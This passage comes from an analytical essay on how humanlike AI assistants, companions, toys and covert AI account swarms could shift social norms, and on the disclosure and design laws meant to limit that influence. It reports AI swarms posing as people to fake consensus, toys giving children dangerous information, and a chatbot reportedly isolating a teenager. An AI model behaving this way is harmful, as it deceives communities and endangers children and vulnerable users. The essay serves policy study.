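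But none of these studies compared writing suggestions with a humanlike chatbot making the same case, so they leave open whether seeming human adds any influence. Humanlike design might also increase influence by getting people to talk to the chatbot more. People sent more messages to the most humanlike version of GPT-4o than to the least humanlike one, although they trusted it no more. A companion chatbot that is no more persuasive per message could still influence its users more over a year if they talk to it every evening. Most laboratory experiments would miss this because the researchers decide how long each conversation lasts.

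The rival argument is also weaker for obligations than for attitudes. Someone who cares about an AI companion's approval may follow its rules for that reason, though none of the experiments has tested this over months of use.

### A small shift in a large population

Suppose 50 million people use an assistant that favours a convention, such as splitting restaurant bills equally. Suppose also that users' attitudes to the convention are normally distributed and half of them approve of it. If the assistant shifts each user's attitude toward approval by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter of the shift that writing suggestions produced in one session, the share who approve rises to Φ(0.05) = 52.0%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. About one million more people would then approve.

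An experimenter would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size, but the label experiments each had fewer than 2,000 people in total. If humanlike design made the assistant 25% more influential, that would add about 250,000 people to the million, but detecting the difference between the plain and humanlike versions would take about 100,000 people per group. An effect of perceived agency could therefore be too small for any of these experiments to detect and still matter across a whole population.

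The estimate of one million depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Average shift | Share who approve | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 52.0% | 1.0 million |
| Humanlike design adds 25% | 0.0625 | 52.5% | 1.2 million |
| Half of the shift fades | 0.025 | 51.0% | 0.5 million |
| People also move by 30% of their friends' average shift | 0.071 | 52.8% | 1.4 million |
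| A new push each month, with 90% of the total shift lasting until the next | 0.5 | 69.1% | 9.6 million |
| Half of the users have a rival assistant that pushes equally hard the other way | 0 | 50.0% | None |

The original example assumes that one user's change of mind does not affect anyone else's. If friends influence one another, they may amplify the shift, as in the table, or pull each other back to the old view.

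The most important factor is how much of the shift persists over time. If each monthly push adds *s*, and a fraction *r* of the total shift lasts until the next push, the total eventually reaches *s*/(1 − *r*). In the table, this is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. This assumes the fiftieth push works as well as the first, which is unlikely once users have heard the argument many times. The evidence on persistence is thin. In one study with a weak control group, changes in moral judgement after a five-minute chat seemed to last two weeks. Nobody has measured the effect of a year of such chats.

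The example also leaves out opposing influence from families, newspapers and competing assistants, which can cancel the shift completely. A government or company that controlled the only assistant people could use would face less of this opposing influence.

### Simulated public agreement

Covert AI accounts influence people differently from an assistant known to be a machine. Readers take these accounts for other people, so they draw false conclusions about what their community does and approves of. Bicchieri calls these two kinds of belief empirical and normative expectations. The accounts can distort both without changing anyone's own opinion.

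Suppose a neighbourhood forum has 200 members, and 80 of them think people should be allowed to let their dogs off the lead in the park. Someone adds 60 fake accounts that all agree. Now 140 of the 260 accounts, or 54%, seem to approve. None of the real members has changed their mind, but a newcomer would reasonably conclude that most local people accept dogs off the lead. If dog owners act on the same impression, loose dogs will become common and the perceived descriptive norm will become partly accurate.

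Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could do this on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages. A swarm could join many communities and make a minority view look like a broad consensus. By staying for a long time, it could also change a community's language and sense of identity.

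Schroeder and colleagues argue that readers will give too much weight to agreement among a swarm's accounts, which is not independent because one operator controls them. They also expect people to follow apparent peer norms more than evidence. They say both predictions depend on what platforms reward and how they rank posts.

The clearest field evidence that Schroeder and colleagues cite predates generative AI and suggests caution. In Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes limits on cost and speed that constrained human operators. But cheaper posts do not guarantee more readers. If the Russian campaign failed to change opinions because its posts reached so few people, an AI swarm would also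 need to reach more people to succeed.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still treats swarms as a plausible near-future development, with their full capabilities only emerging. It calls for researchers to find observable signs of swarm-like behaviour, so it may be some time before anyone can measure how swarms affect people's beliefs about norms.

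Exposing a swarm of fake accounts can also mislead people about norms. Those who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing real neighbours or accuse them of being bots, and would then underestimate how much people really agree.

### AI toys and companions

Children and teenagers already use humanlike AI widely. *L'impact de l'utilisation de jouets dotés d'IA sur le cerveau* (Depond, 2026) puts worldwide sales of AI toys in 2025 at 22 million, 10 million of them presented as educational. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said talking to an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking to friends.

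Wiener also reports serious harms. AI plush toys have told children how to light matches and where to find knives and pills, and have discussed sexual topics. Adam Raine, who first used ChatGPT for help with math homework, died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. In Wiener's account, the chatbot had isolated him from his family and friends.

These cases justify concern, but they involve dangerous information and isolation more than norm learning. A toy that tells a child where to find matches is dangerous even if the child thinks of it as a talking book. An AI companion that isolates a teenager from his friends could affect which norms he learns by leaving him fewer people to learn them from.

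University of Washington researchers watched eight children play with AI toys. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how initial curiosity gave way to frustration and antipathy. Eight children are too few to show how common this is, but a child is unlikely to want the approval of a toy that annoys them.

The robots in the sticker and puzzle experiments seemed to influence children. If a well-liked toy can do the same, it might encourage sharing or persistence, particularly in a child with few playmates, but it could just as easily make selfishness look normal.

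Both experiments were short, but a child may keep a toy for years. If Heyes is right that repetition and reward drive early learning, making a toy less humanlike would reduce its influence only if the change also made the toy's praise less rewarding or led the child to play with it less.

California has gone further than restricting the design of such toys. Until the start of 2031, it bans the manufacture and sale of toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that a ban applies however safe a toy is and denies children technology that might benefit them. But the evidence for those benefits is no stronger than the evidence that toys teach bad norms. The ban makes more sense as a way to give manufacturers time to fix toys that discuss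 knives and pills.

Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives a different reason for avoiding AI toys, which is that they often break the rule that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy. Children who invent a game's rules themselves may learn something about how rules work that they would miss if the toy supplied the rules.

### Telling people that the source is an AI

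Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that calling a chatbot an "assistant" or putting a general banner about AI on a website does not meet this requirement.

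According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the duty relies on people making more informed decisions, avoiding overreliance and calibrating their trust when they know they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure is unlikely to have these effects when people already know, as nearly all the British adults who talked to the policy chatbot did. The chatbot influenced people less when they saw its instructions to persuade them, but Article 50's duty for chatbots requires disclosing only that they are AI. Disclosure can even increase reliance, as the AI label did when people judged faces.

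The case for disclosure is stronger when accounts pose as people. A reader who knows that 60 of the forum's accounts are machines can discount them when judging what the neighbours think. According to William Fry, another law firm, the guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. But someone running a covert campaign has an incentive to ignore the rule. Article 50's labelling duties do not apply to platforms that only carry such posts, though the Commission strongly encourages them to keep any existing labels.

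Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination between accounts and offer ways to verify that a user is human. They also want platforms to stop paying for fake engagement, because it can currently increase a platform's revenue. Verification can also cause problems, since many people lack identity documents and dissidents may need to stay anonymous, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified users post without revealing their names.

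California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies on a similar mechanism. It requires operators to say that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was (LegiScan, *SB 243*, 2025). At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

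The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill that was meant to address emotional manipulation and would have required operators to take steps against manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. The enacted law has no such requirement. Someone can know that a companion is software and still depend on it, so correcting a mistake about what it is may do little to prevent manipulation.

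SB 243 also applies only to chatbots that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, and so probably excludes most writing assistants. If the rival argument is right, the law leaves out tools that deserve as much attention as the ones it covers.

### Limits on humanlike design

A newer California law, Adam's Law, restricts how companion chatbots behave with children. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also try to prevent it from expressing romantic interest, excessively flattering the child or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child will be able to chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The law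 replaces SB 243's specific duties towards minors.

The ban on claiming emotions is based on the idea that children become attached to a chatbot, or trust it too much, because they think it can feel. The evidence for this is mixed, since children who heard that a robot lacked a humanlike mind trusted it less but felt just as close to it. Time limits are based on the simpler idea that less exposure means less influence. They should work even if humanlikeness matters only because it keeps children talking, but they don't restrict what a chatbot says within the two hours.

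China's rules also focus on attachment. Five government agencies published measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence and information security among the risks that led to the measures. Like Adam's Law, the measures are based on the idea that people can come to depend on a machine they know is a machine.

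Experiments on adults suggest that limits on humanlike design in chatbots would reduce engagement more reliably than they would reduce trust. Removing the word "I" from chatbots' replies would probably change little. Removing speech might do more, but it would also make chatbots harder to use for people who cannot read well.

### Limits on content

Restrictions on content assume that a message can do harm regardless of who or what delivers it. This assumption fits the experiments in which the same words had similar effects under different labels. SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and Adam's Law requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or others, or to use drugs or alcohol. These rules protect children even if perceived agency makes no difference.

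Content rules are more troubling when they concern values on which people reasonably disagree. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes a draft of China's measures that would have barred content that endangers national security or involves gambling, obscenity or illegal religious activities. A government that decides what every chatbot in a country may say about religion or politics has the concentrated influence that people fear companies might gain. The columnist example also applies to such a government, because nothing cancels out a single authority's biases.

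### Teaching people how AI works

Teaching people how a system produces its answers has the advantage of covering plain tools as well as humanlike ones, but it assumes that this understanding will help people judge the answers better. The evidence for this is mixed. The video that presented language models as machines made people more sensitive to self-contradictions but didn't reduce their overall reliance. In the die-rolling experiment, people followed an algorithm's advice to lie even when they knew it was a next-word predictor.

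People may need to learn less about how language models work and more about who controls them and what those people want. A user can know that a chatbot predicts words without knowing that someone has instructed it to promote a policy. To guard against covert accounts, people could learn that many accounts agreeing online may not belong to many different people. Schroeder and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise such manipulation before a campaign begins. This teaching may still not protect people from biased writing suggestions, since warnings did little to help.
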